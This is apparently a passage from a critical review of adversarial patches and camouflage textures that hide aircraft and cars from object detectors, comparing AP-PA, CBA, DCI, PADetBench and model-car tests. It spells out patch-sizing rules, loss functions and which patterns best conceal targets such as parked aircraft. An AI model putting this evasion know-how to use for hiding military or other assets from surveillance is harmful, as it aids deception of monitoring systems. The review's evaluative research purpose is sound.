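Du and colleagues present their results as a threat to the analysis of satellite pictures, but a camera 40 or 60 metres away resolves far more detail than one with a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the roof sheet would measure about 4 pixels by 3. The strips would be narrower than a pixel, so the image would blend them with the road.

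### AP-PA: scaling the patch to the aircraft

A large aircraft has much more room for a pattern. Lian, Mei and two colleagues (2022) targeted aircraft with their adaptive-patch-based physical attack (AP-PA) in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*. All four were at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an.

AP-PA sets the patch's size from the target's box. If the box is $w_t$ wide and $h_t$ high, the patch is a square with sides of

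$$w_p = \sqrt{r_s\, w_t\, h_t}$$

where $r_s$ is the fraction of the box's area that the patch should cover. The patch goes either on the centre of the aircraft or on the ground beside it. In the second case, its centre lies $h_t/r_d$ above the aircraft's centre in the picture, and $r_d$ controls the distance.

If the aircraft's box is 35 metres square, $r_s$ is 0.1 and $r_d$ is 1.5 (all invented values), the patch is 11 metres wide, or 37 pixels at a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres. It lies on the ground with its centre 23 metres from the aircraft's centre, just clear of the fuselage. The researchers mostly used patterns of 50 by 50 colour squares, so each image pixel would average fewer than two squares in each direction. A camera could therefore record much of the pattern, which is impossible with a small decal on a car.

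These rules work in an edited picture but fit a real airfield less well. For example, when a cross-shaped aircraft 35 metres long and wide turns by 45 degrees, its upright box shrinks to about 25 metres square, and the formula reduces the patch from 11 metres to 8. A printed sheet would stay the same size. "Above" also means towards the top of the picture, whichever way the aircraft points, so the patch may lie off the nose of one aircraft and off the wingtip of another. However, AP-PA applies random rotations and changes of scale during the calculation, which should make the pattern less sensitive to such differences.

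The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i(\mathrm{obj}) + \alpha L_{tv} + \beta L_{nps}$$

where $P_i(\mathrm{obj})$ is the objectness of the $i$-th detected object after duplicate removal, $L_{tv}$ is a smoothness term and $L_{nps}$ is the non-printability score. The main novelty is the average. Earlier overhead attacks, including the Adelaide one, minimised only the highest score. If three aircraft score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the highest-score rule learns from the first aircraft alone, while the average learns from all three.

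The average score can rise when the detector loses an aircraft, because AP-PA keeps only detections that score at least 0.4, during both training and testing. Suppose two aircraft score 0.90 and 0.41, an average of 0.655. If the second score falls to 0.39, AP-PA discards that detection and the average rises to 0.90, although the detector now finds one fewer aircraft. The gradient does not include these jumps, so the search still moves in a useful direction. But an aircraft below the threshold stops contributing to the loss, and an operator using a lower threshold might still find it.

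### How AP-PA performed in edited pictures

The researchers trained ten detectors on DOTA, a public collection of 2,806 overhead images, and computed the patches on another collection, RSOD. They treated everything a detector found in an unaltered picture as correct, so average precision starts at 100%. For patches on the aircraft, they also tested random-noise patches of the same size, because any patch hides part of the aircraft.

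The paper claims that the patch lowered average precision by as much as 87.86 percentage points when its designers had access to the detector, and by 85.48 when they didn't. Both figures are for YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO model in the test. The drops are measured from the 94.19% average precision with the noise patch, which is a more careful baseline than 100%. The patch had much less effect on most of the newer detectors. YOLOv5x still reached 73.9% with a patch computed against it, and Swin Transformer, a transformer-based detector, reached 73.6%.

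Lian and colleagues compared AP-PA with a 2019 method by Thys et al., which hides people by minimising the highest score. When the patch was placed on the target and tested on the detector it was computed against, AP-PA did 2 to 4 points better on six of the YOLO models and 14 points better on Faster R-CNN. It did 7 points worse on YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5 model. AP-PA's averaging of the scores therefore seems to help, but only modestly on most detectors.

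Moving the patch from the aircraft to the ground made it more effective against seven of the ten detectors. Patches computed against other detectors also transferred better to Swin Transformer, leaving its average precision at 58% to 69% when they lay on the ground, compared with 79% to 86% when they lay on the aircraft. One possible reason is that detectors use the surroundings as evidence for an aircraft. But the researchers didn't test random patches on the ground, reasoning that a patch beside an aircraft covers none of it. A large square of random colours might also disturb the surroundings, so the results don't show how much the computed pattern added.

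### CBA: patterning the ground and leaving the aircraft bare

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), at the same university, took the use of the ground further in *CBA* (Contextual Background Attack) by making a patterned sheet for an aircraft to stand on. They argue that patches work better when they are larger and closer to the target, and that detectors give a lot of weight to the area around an aircraft. A sheet under the whole aircraft can be large and close without covering any of it.

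The process starts with a photograph of a model aircraft on a black background. A program finds the aircraft's outline and makes two masks: $M_{ac}$, which is 1 on the aircraft and 0 elsewhere, and $M_{bg} = 1 - M_{ac}$. The combined picture is

$$p = p_0 \odot M_{ac} + p^* \odot M_{bg}$$

where $p_0$ is the original photograph and $p^*$ is the pattern. The program changes only the background, so the aircraft keeps its ordinary paint.

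A hole cut to fit one model aircraft doesn't fit the many aircraft shapes in a dataset of real overhead pictures, so a pattern placed under those aircraft would cover parts of some of them. The researchers therefore paste the whole square, including its photographed model, beside a real aircraft. The detector then usually finds both, and the loss averages their scores, which trains the pattern to hide both the aircraft on it and the one next to it. The only other term in the loss is for smoothness, without AP-PA's limit on printable colours.

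The table gives average precision in percent from the two papers' tests on edited pictures. Each pattern was computed against the detector in its row.

| Detector | Random noise on aircraft | AP-PA on aircraft | AP-PA on ground | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 | 62.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9 | 83.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 68.6 |
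| YOLOv5m | 96.4 | 73.5 | 55.2 | 68.3 |
| YOLOv5l | 96.7 | 72.1 | 54.2 | 73.3 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| SSD | 75.7 | 25.1 | 44.6 | 39.7 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 |

CBA did worse than AP-PA's ground patch on eight of the ten detectors. But the comparison is a poor test of CBA's purpose, because its sheet lay beside the real aircraft, as in training, rather than under them. The model in the middle of the sheet also took up space that AP-PA could use for its own pattern.

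### What stood in for real aircraft

Neither team tested a full-size aircraft. The AP-PA researchers printed their patches, photographed them and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in dataset images. Some detection scores fell to zero. This test includes the printer's and camera's colour errors, but the patch and the aircraft were not photographed together under the same lighting and atmospheric conditions. The researchers also photographed model aircraft with patches from several angles and distances. They report success for most targets, but give only example pictures and no success rate.

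A pasted photograph may also look out of place in its surroundings, which could itself disturb a detector. According to Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), Chen and colleagues worked on this mismatch in 2024. They calculated the patch with the help of image harmonisation, which adjusts a pasted object's colours to suit the picture around it.

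CBA's physical test was much more systematic. The team placed 18 model aircraft (1:400 scale) on patterns printed with an office laser printer and ran 20 detectors on the photographs. They averaged each detector's confidence over the 18 aircraft, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. The table shows some of the results. Each pattern was again computed against the detector in its row, and lower values mean better concealment.

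| Detector | No pattern | AP-PA on aircraft | AP-PA on ground | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| SSD | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Swin Transformer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| RetinaNet | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

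CBA hid all 18 models from ten of the 20 detectors. AP-PA's ground patches barely lowered the scores, though they had beaten CBA on most detectors in edited pictures. The two tables use different measures, average confidence and average precision, so their numbers aren't comparable, but the change in ranking is too large to be due to the measure alone.

Size and position could explain CBA's advantage, since its sheet surrounds the aircraft and AP-PA's patch lies to one side. To check this, Lian and colleagues put AP-PA patterns the same size as the CBA sheets under the model aircraft. The detectors still found the aircraft with little change in confidence, which suggests that CBA's particular pattern matters. The comparison is also a rough control for busy backgrounds, though weaker than a full control because the paper presents it through example pictures.

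The Adelaide strips also lay on the ground, but outdoors they worked less well than the roof sheets. This is compatible with CBA's result. Woo and Lee suggest that ground patterns depend on exact alignment with the vehicle, whereas a roof sheet moves with it, and CBA's experimenters could place each model precisely. CBA's models also stood on a continuous pattern, while the narrow Adelaide strips left most of the ground around the car uncovered.

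### Transfer between detectors in the model test

A CBA sheet computed against YOLOv5n hid every model from seven other detectors, including YOLOv2, RetinaNet and VarifocalNet. It worked better on VarifocalNet than the sheet computed against VarifocalNet itself, which left an average confidence of 0.44. The paper reports that no average exceeded 0.208 in this test, but its fuller results include 0.391 for YOLOv5m, a larger version of YOLOv5n.

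How well a sheet worked depended greatly on the detector it was computed against. A sheet computed against YOLOv2 hid the models completely from YOLOv2 but barely affected YOLOv3, where the average was 0.88, compared with 0.90 without a pattern. With a sheet computed against FoveaBox, another of the 20 detectors, the average for YOLOv5x was 0.84. Lian and colleagues suggest that a weak detector gives the calculation too little information to fool a stronger one. That could explain the YOLOv2 result, but FoveaBox is not obviously weak, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

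An average can also hide differences between models. The average score is 0.2 if a detector misses 14 of the 18 models and reports the other four at 0.9, but also if it reports all 18 at 0.2. An operator using a threshold of 0.25 would find four aircraft in the first case and none in the second, which would matter to someone trying to conceal an airfield.

### From a printed page to an airfield

The scale models make the sheet look more practical than it would be at full size. At 1:400, a 35-metre aircraft is less than 9 cm long and fits on a sheet of office paper. At full size, even a square sheet no wider than the aircraft would cover about 1,200 square metres. It would also protect the aircraft only while the aircraft was parked in the right place. Li and colleagues addressed the size of the pattern in a 2025 paper on background patches, which Woo and Lee describe as balancing effectiveness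 against area. Li and colleagues' method looks for Pareto-efficient patches, those for which no other patch is both smaller and more effective.

Reducing the scale preserves the shapes but not the viewing conditions. At 1:400, the 30 cm of ground covered by one satellite pixel corresponds to 0.75 mm of paper, so a camera close to the model can match the satellite's resolution. But light from a real airfield passes through the atmosphere to reach a satellite, while there is almost no air between the camera and the paper. The CBA team's pattern kept working when they varied the lighting and viewing angle, but these changes don't reproduce haze. A full-size sheet would also get dirty, fade and crease.

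Despite these limits, the CBA results are important because they show that a pattern around an unpainted object can suppress detection by many different models, even after being printed and photographed. It is still unknown whether the effect survives at full scale.

### How much of the effect comes from the computed pattern

Woo and Lee, at Incheon National University in South Korea, repeated the digital part of the Adelaide study in June 2026 and reported mean average precision as well as objectness scores. YOLOv3's mean average precision was 56.2% with no sheet on the roof, 20.0% with a random sheet, and 6.0% with a computed one. The random sheet therefore lowered it by 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed sheet. The gap was wider on objectness, where the computed sheet cut the average score by 73% and the random one by 29%.

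The choice of measure also changes the conclusion about weather. Du and colleagues found that adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the training pictures made the patterns less effective, even in tests with simulated weather. Woo and Lee draw the same conclusion from their objectness scores. But in their table, the patterns trained with weather reduced the detector's mean average precision more in all six comparisons, so they worked better by this measure. For the roof sheet, the figure was 4.1% with weather training and 6.0% without it. Their results therefore don't settle whether weather training helps.

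Smoothness had a clearer effect. With no smoothness term, the ground strips cut the objectness score by 33%. A moderate setting cut it by 81%, and a very strong one, which made the pattern almost a single colour, cut it by 47%. The CBA team saw the same tendency with printed sheets and models. Some smoothing helps the pattern survive being photographed, but too much removes the parts that disturb the detector.

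Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with a control of the same size. They tested four detectors and also segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. After they subtracted the control's success rate, no detector had a net attack success above 0.026. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from putting any object of that size on the vehicle. The decals were small and placed on vehicle roofs, which left far less room for a pattern than CBA's sheets, but the finding is a strong reason to distrust any overhead result without such a control.

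Their attention maps also show that the decal weakened the segmentation models' evidence for a vehicle in the area it covered and didn't draw the models' attention to itself. CBA can't work in quite this way, because its pattern covers none of the aircraft.

### Printable colours and the field evidence

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. AP-PA allows for this with its non-printability score, but Shrestha and colleagues, at universities in Thailand and Australia, object that researchers usually base such scores on a generic set of colours instead of measuring their own printer. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and limited the program to the colours their printer had produced.

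In simulation, this colour restriction strengthened the attack on three of six ordinary segmentation models and weakened it on two of four detectors. Neither the number of colours nor their intensity explained the difference. Among sets of colours that differed only in hue, net success ranged from 0.035 to 0.136. A designer therefore can't predict from a generic score how a particular printer will change a pattern's effect.

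The same team then ran physical tests of printed decals and detected no transfer from simulation. However, the tests only ruled out transfer rates above 0.133, and the simulated rate was 0.121, so the decals could work as predicted or not at all.

Other field evidence is scarcer than the number of papers suggests. Woo and Lee's paper and the Adelaide study provide only one outdoor test between them. Woo and Lee credit their physical results to the Adelaide study, and the scores and total numbers of video frames are identical in both papers. Only Woo and Lee's digital experiments are new, but Shrestha and colleagues cite their paper as independent support for a large gap between digital and physical results. Shrestha and colleagues also cite two other studies. Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches against overhead detectors and concluded that the attack is much harder than earlier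 work implied. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patches meant to hide vehicles became less effective as the viewing distance increased.

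## Testing robustness in simulation

Outdoor evidence is scarce partly because it is expensive to collect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* that evaluators testing a real car have to close the road and put a coating or stickers on the bodywork, and can't repeat exactly the same conditions for a second pattern. The journal version, *Exploring the Physical-World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023), cites a RAND Corporation estimate that establishing the safety of self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles of test data. That estimate concerns driving, not camouflage, but simulation makes testing more practical in both cases. A simulator can render the same street, camera position and sun height for every texture being compared.

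### How DCI makes a picture

*Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test set called DCI, for "Discrete and Continuous Instant-level". All five authors were at Beihang University. Jiang and colleagues later described DCI at greater length. Their team came from Beihang, from a simulation laboratory in Beijing, and from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company.

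DCI makes its images much as FCA does: CARLA draws the street, and the Neural Mesh Renderer draws the painted car. DCI passes positions and the strength, colour and direction of the light from one renderer to the other. Earlier pipelines passed only positions, so the car looked equally bright at noon and at night.

A common formula for the brightness of a painted point, leaving out colour, is

$$c = a\,\big(I_a + I_d \max(0,\, n \cdot l)\big)$$

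where $a$ is the brightness of the paint, $I_a$ is the general light from all sides, $I_d$ is the light from the sun or a lamp, and $n \cdot l$ is 1 for a surface that faces the lamp and 0 for one that is edge-on to it. Take paint with a brightness of 0.5 and a noon setting of $I_a$ = 0.4 and $I_d$ = 0.6. A panel facing the sun has a brightness of 0.50 and one facing away has 0.20. If both lights drop to 0.1 at night, the panels have 0.10 and 0.05.

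This corrects the overall brightness but leaves out some other ways that outdoor conditions change how paint looks. DCI varies the haze in its street scenes, but none of the values passed between the renderers describes haze, so a car may look clear on a foggy road. RAUCA's lighting network was built to avoid this fault. The renderer also still lacks shadows and reflections.

### Seven scenes and 20,000 locations

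The continuous part of DCI follows a car through seven everyday scenes. In one, a fixed monitoring camera films a traffic circle. The other six show a driver's view while leaving a car park, turning left, driving straight ahead (two scenes) and standing still (two scenes). Both papers also mention a drone's view, but none of the listed scenes has one. Each scene is shown at clear noon, on a clear night and at a wet, cloudy sunset. To move vehicles along plausible routes, the program connects CARLA's preset starting points and finds the shortest path between them with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm.

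The discrete part sacrifices continuity to include more variety, with 40 camera angles, 15 distances and more than 20,000 locations under different light and haze. Using every combination would produce at least 12 million pictures, so the researchers presumably sampled only some of them.

### What the DCI tests found

The researchers put three textures on an Audi e-tron. They computed two with DAS and ASA, which attack a model's attention, and one with FCA, which attacks the detector's outputs. They tested the textures on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv6, a one-stage detector from 2022, and measured average precision (AP) for the class "car".

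ASA lowered AP by an average of 14.51 points over the three detectors, compared with 7.71 for FCA and 7.34 for DAS. Most of its lead came from YOLOv3, where it lowered AP by 23.8 points. On YOLOv6, ASA and DAS both lowered AP by 7.7 points. Neither paper names the detector used to compute each texture, so it is unclear whether YOLOv3's large drop is a white-box result.

YOLOv6 was the most robust, with an average drop of 6.79 points according to the main text, which agrees with the listed scores. Both abstracts give 6.59. The average drop was 9.32 points for Faster R-CNN and 13.44 for YOLOv3.

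The papers present these averages as results for the discrete part, but they seem to come from the seven continuous scenes. For each texture and detector, Zhang and colleagues list 21 scores, one for each scene in each kind of weather. The plain averages of those scores match ten of the twelve "overall" figures to within 0.01 point and the other two to within about 0.1. Pictures from 20,000 other locations would be unlikely to give the same numbers. The drops of 14.51 and 6.79 points therefore probably describe only the seven scenes, and the discrete part appears to have no published results.

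The next table shows how much the scenes differ. "Original" is AP in percent for the ordinary paint, and "change" is the average effect of the three textures in points. (The longer paper lists the drops one row out of step with the scenes, so the changes here follow from the shorter paper's scores.)

| Scene | YOLOv3: original | Change | YOLOv6: original | Change | Faster R-CNN: original | Change |
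|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic circle | 63.4 | −20.7 | 87.0 | −17.9 | 19.4 | −8.0 |
| Car park | 23.0 | −10.0 | 32.3 | −14.7 | 33.6 | −19.2 |
| Stationary A | 66.3 | −26.0 | 69.0 | −12.8 | 67.9 | −10.2 |
| Straight A | 80.9 | −7.1 | 82.5 | −0.5 | 81.9 | −6.4 |
| Left turn | 48.0 | +7.4 | 64.3 | +7.0 | 18.3 | −2.9 |
| Stationary B | 98.8 | −25.7 | 100.0 | −6.2 | 100.0 | −7.1 |
| Straight B | 76.7 | −11.3 | 78.7 | −2.5 | 76.6 | −11.5 |

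In the left-turn scene, the textures made the car easier for both YOLO models to find. With DAS at noon, YOLOv3's AP rose from 42.2% to 69.6%. Bright paint may have made the car stand out from its background, but the researchers didn't test a random pattern, so this can't be checked. The ranking of the attacks also changes with the scene. In the traffic circle, DAS did better than ASA on all three detectors.

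All three detectors found nearly every unpainted car in the second stationary scene, but they did worse in the first stationary scene than in either scene of driving straight ahead. These results only partly support the conclusion in both papers that detectors do better in stationary scenes.

They also conclude that results were similar in different weather. The averages for unpainted cars support this, at least for YOLOv3, which scored 67% at noon, 67% at night and 62% at sunset. Scores within individual scenes were less consistent. In the traffic circle, YOLOv3 scored 77% on the unpainted car at noon and 39% at night. The effect of the paint varied even more. In the second straight-road scene, ASA cut YOLOv3's AP by 48 points at noon, 22 at sunset and only 3 at night. Darkness probably hides the pattern from the camera, as in the darker Adv-Camou scenes, and averaging day and night results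 together would obscure this effect.

Some of these drops may come from the detector mislabeling the car rather than missing it. In one example picture, YOLOv3 labels the ordinary car "car" with 87% confidence and the same car in FCA paint "kite" with 85%.

### Are attacks near a limit?

In the car park, the precision-recall curves for the three textures looked alike, although the designers had not restricted how far a texture could depart from the original paint. (AP is roughly the area under such a curve.) Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest that different attacks share a "limiting factor" and that further improvement may be approaching a limit. The journal version also proposes that each detector may have a floor below which no attack can push its curve.

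The scores in that scene differ more than this implies. At noon, YOLOv3's AP was 14.9% with FCA, 13.1% with DAS and 1.5% with ASA. At sunset, the three scores were within about two points of each other, but the AP for the unpainted car was only 22%, which left little room for them to differ.

The training was also very short. The program went through the pictures once, one at a time, with a step size of 0.00001. If it made 20,000 updates with the simplest update rule and a steady gradient of 0.6, a colour value would move by 20,000 × 0.00001 × 0.6, or 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is only a rough estimate, because real gradients differ in size and often cancel, and the papers don't include the update rule. Still, if the three textures had barely changed from their starting colours, they might well perform alike. The researchers didn't report whether longer training would have made them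 perform differently.

In the common test by Lou and colleagues, the later R-PGA attack reduced the AP50 of both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN to just over 2%, far below their scores with FCA. The limited effect of the DCI textures on these two older detectors was therefore not due to a limit on how far the detectors' scores could fall. The answer is less clear for YOLOv6, but a larger benchmark provides some evidence.

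### What PADetBench keeps the same

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors, of which 25 are one-stage, 15 are two-stage and eight use transformers. The attacks target vehicles, people and traffic signs. The team was from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, and its lead author, Jiawei Lian, had also led the work on AP-PA and CBA. The code and images are public, whereas DCI's data are available only on request.

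PADetBench loads each pattern into CARLA and repeats the same pictures with the same weather, sun, camera and place. Only the paint changes. Every attack gets

$$3 \times 10 \times 2 \times 8 \times 5 \times 3 = 7{,}200$$

pictures, from three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three places. There are matching sets with no pattern and with random noise. Smaller sets of 100 pictures vary one condition at a time.

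PADetBench uses recall at 50% overlap as its main measure instead of AP. Lian and colleagues reason that an attacker wants the detector to miss objects, and the miss rate is 1 minus the recall. Recall is a closer measure of concealment than AP, but the standard calculation of both also counts boxes with confidence scores well below the threshold a detector would use in practice.

### What PADetBench found

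*ACTIVE* was among the strongest vehicle attacks. The table gives results for eight of the detectors, in percent.

| Detector | AP50: original | AP50: random | AP50: *ACTIVE* | Recall: original | Recall: random | Recall: *ACTIVE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 88.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| YOLOv6 | 90.7 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 90.3 |
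| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 84.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 |
| DETR | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 74.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 |
| DDQ | 80.9 | 55.0 | 45.7 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 97.2 |
| DINO | 78.0 | 35.1 | 23.6 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| PVT | 82.8 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 82.7 |

The random pattern alone caused much of the drop in AP50. *ACTIVE* lowered AP50 by only 1.6 points more than random noise did on YOLOv5, and by 3 points more on YOLOv8. DETR's performance almost collapsed under the random pattern, as it did in the PAV-Camou tests. Computing the pattern made the clearest difference on PVT, where random noise lowered AP50 by 11 points and *ACTIVE* lowered it by 47.

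Whether a detector appears robust can depend on the measure used. Lian and colleagues single out DDQ for its robustness, but although *ACTIVE* reduced DDQ's recall by only about 1 point, it reduced its AP50 by 35 points. DDQ probably still drew a box on the painted car but gave it a much lower score, so false alarms ranked above it. Neither recall nor AP50 measures whether an operator would have seen the car.

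*ACTIVE* lowered YOLOv6's AP50 by 16 points, and random noise lowered it by about half as much. This is compatible with attacks having stalled against newer detectors, but it doesn't show that they have reached a limit, because *ACTIVE* dates from 2023 and its designers did not use YOLOv6 to compute it.

Lian and colleagues report that physical attacks cut average vehicle recall across the full set of detectors by up to 50%, though some attacks had success rates below 20%. The YOLO series, RTMDet and a detector built on EfficientNet resisted most of them, and high accuracy on ordinary pictures did not guarantee resistance. The researchers conclude that attack methods lag behind detectors. However, at least three of the patterns in the vehicle test were designed for other tasks, one for overhead detection and two for misleading software that estimates distance. Their weak results show that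 a pattern doesn't carry over easily from one task to another, which is a separate question from how far camouflage has advanced.

Many attacks also did worse than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues suggest that newer detectors and harder conditions both contributed. To test the effect of conditions, they repeated several attacks on YOLOv7 without rain, snow, fog, night scenes or distant cameras, and the attacks became more effective. Published results therefore seem to depend a good deal on clear, close-range images.

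### Counting the views around a car

Eight directions leave gaps of 45 degrees. If a texture fails over a range 20 degrees wide, every one of the eight cameras may miss that range. A viewpoint sweep uses much smaller steps. Steps of two degrees around the car give 360 ÷ 2, or 180 directions, counting 0 and 360 degrees as one. With eight camera elevations, the total is

$$8 \times 180 = 1{,}440$$

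views for each distance. The failing range would then appear in about ten pictures at each elevation where it occurs.

PADetBench uses 16 views (2 × 8) at each distance. Replacing them with this sweep, with everything else unchanged, would require 90 times as many images, or 648,000 per texture. Evaluators therefore have to choose between testing many viewpoints and testing many kinds of weather, cars and places.

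A simple average over the sweep also gives too much weight to high cameras. At a distance of 10 metres, neighbouring camera positions are 35 cm apart at ground level but 17 cm apart at an elevation of 60 degrees, because the circle around the car shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the elevation. Suppose a detector misses the car in 20% of views at ground level and 80% at 60 degrees. The simple average is 50%, but weighting each ring of cameras by its circumference gives (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.5) ÷ 1.5, or 40%. Neither average suits every purpose, because a roadside camera sees the car only from the lowest elevations, where bare tyres often give it away, and a drone may see it only from the highest.

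Two views that are two degrees apart show almost the same panels against almost the same background, so the camouflage usually succeeds or fails in both. 1,440 pictures therefore amount to fewer than 1,440 separate trials. If the car stays in one street throughout, the sweep tests the camouflage thoroughly there but not in any other street.

### What a simulated score can't establish

Testing on more rendered pictures reduces chance error but not errors in the rendering, so a benchmark result can be very precise and still be wrong for a real car. If 7,200 pictures were independent, a miss rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. In the test by Suryanto and colleagues, switching renderers changed YOLOv3's AP50 for the FCA texture by 40 points.

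Both benchmarks also leave out manufacturing the pattern and photographing it with a real sensor. The computed colours go straight onto the 3D model, with no colour shift from ink, no panel gaps and no dirt. Lian and colleagues themselves describe the loss in going from a digital pattern to a physical one as often uncontrollable and unpredictable. Testing textures under the same simulated conditions makes the comparison fair but doesn't measure that loss.

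PADetBench argues that its pictures are realistic by asking readers to pick out the simulated images in a set, then revealing that all of them came from a game engine. This tests only how the images look to people. A detector may respond to small regularities in rendered surfaces that people overlook, and it may miss a simulated car for reasons unrelated to its paint. The DCI detectors scored only 23% to 34% on the unpainted car in the car park, and the test doesn't show how much of this was due to a difficult scene and how much to artificial images.

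The scenes in the longer DCI paper are not exhaustive and may leave out extreme conditions, according to its journal version. Even a complete set of scenes would need checking against photographs. The most direct check would be to paint a car, photograph it from known positions, rebuild the same views in the simulator and compare the detector's scores for each matching pair of images. If the two sets of scores rose and fell together, evaluators could trust the simulator to rank textures, even if its absolute scores were too high or too low. Neither benchmark includes such a comparison.

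## Tests on printed models and a full-size car

DAS, FCA, CAC, RAUCA and R-PGA were all tested with printed textures on model cars, a cheap way to include printing and photography. For *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a full-size Peugeot in a computed texture and found a much smaller effect than in simulation.

### Five tests on model cars

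The table shows results from the papers that introduced each method. "Found" is the percentage of photographs in which the detector found the car. Arrows run from the result for the unpainted model to the result for the painted one. An asterisk marks the detector used to compute the texture, and a dash means the paper's main text gives no figure.

| Method | Object | Scale | Photographs per texture | Viewpoints | Detectors and results (%) |
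|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Toy car | – | 144 | 8 directions, 3 camera angles, 2 distances | Found: YOLOv5 100 → 92, SSD 90 → 56, Faster R-CNN 68 → 44, Mask R-CNN 94 → 55 |
| FCA | Toy car | – | 144 | 8 directions, 3 distances | Found: YOLOv5 100 → 65, SSD 78 → 29, Faster R-CNN 89 → 24, Mask R-CNN 97 → 29 |
| CAC | 3D-printed vehicle | – | – | All round, on a turntable, at several distances | AP50: Faster R-CNN*, low (graph only) |
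| RAUCA, extended | Audi e-tron | 1:12 | 576 | Every 15° round the car, 4 camera elevations, 2 distances | AP50: YOLOv3* 86 → 30, average of six detectors 92 → 45 |
| R-PGA | Audi Q5 | 1:24 | About 1,200 | All round, 2 camera elevations, 20 to 50 cm | AP50: YOLOv3* 91 → 28 |

The DAS and FCA papers call their measure precision, but every score matches a whole number of photographs out of 144, so it appears to be the share in which the detector found the car. (The settings listed in *FCA* would give only 72 photographs. Its score of 78.47% matches 113 out of 144 but no whole number out of 72, so the researchers may have taken two photographs in each setting.)

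Zhou and colleagues give their camera distances as 5 and 10 cm. These figures can hardly be right, because a phone that close to a model about 40 cm long would capture only part of it. Distances of 50 and 100 cm would make more sense, and would correspond to 6 and 12 metres from a full-size car.

The CAC and R-PGA tests each used only the detector that the texture was designed to fool, so they don't show whether the textures would fool other detectors in physical conditions. *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* reports that AP50 rose as the phone moved away from the printed vehicle, and suggests that the camera recorded the pattern less well from a distance.

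### Do the model results hold up?

Some results change considerably when another team repeats the test. Wang and colleagues reported that YOLOv5 missed their DAS toy in 8% of photographs, but in the test described in *FCA*, YOLOv5 found a toy with the DAS texture every time. Zhou and colleagues put the same texture on their Audi and measured an average AP50 of 90.5%, against 92.4% for the bare model.

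FCA's texture was also less effective in the later test. Faster R-CNN detected the original toy in 89% of photographs without the texture and 24% with it. On the Audi, the texture lowered the detector's AP50 only from 96% to 75%. The measures differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

The extended RAUCA texture gave more consistent results. YOLOv3's AP50 was 30% in the designers' own test. Lou and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, measured 35% with the texture on a different model car at half the scale. This is good evidence that a printed texture can badly disrupt the detector it was designed to fool, at least on a scale model.

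None of the five teams photographed a model covered in a random pattern, but comparing computed textures is a partial substitute. In the RAUCA test, average AP50 was 74% with FCA's texture, about 30 points higher than with RAUCA's. Both textures covered the whole body, so unusual paint alone can't explain the difference.

RAUCA was still much less effective outside the simulator. The detectors' average AP50 was 12% of its value for the unpainted car in simulated weather that the calculation had not included, and 48% with the printed models. Distances and lighting also differed between the two tests, so printing may not be the only cause. FCA, by contrast, reduced Faster R-CNN's performance more on the toy car than in simulation.

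Lou and colleagues' photographs show how much the light can matter. The figures are AP50 on YOLOv3, in percent:

| Texture | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| *ACTIVE* | 34.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
| Gradient calibration | 63.5 | 23.5 | 81.5 |
| RAUCA, extended | 36.1 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| R-PGA | 30.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 |

All four computed textures worked best in normal light. The gradient-calibration texture was about as strong as *ACTIVE* there but had little effect in low light. In its designers' own simulation, it had averaged 2.9% across different kinds of light and weather. Unless the rival team's print was a poor copy, that simulation was a very misleading guide to how the method copes with changes in light.

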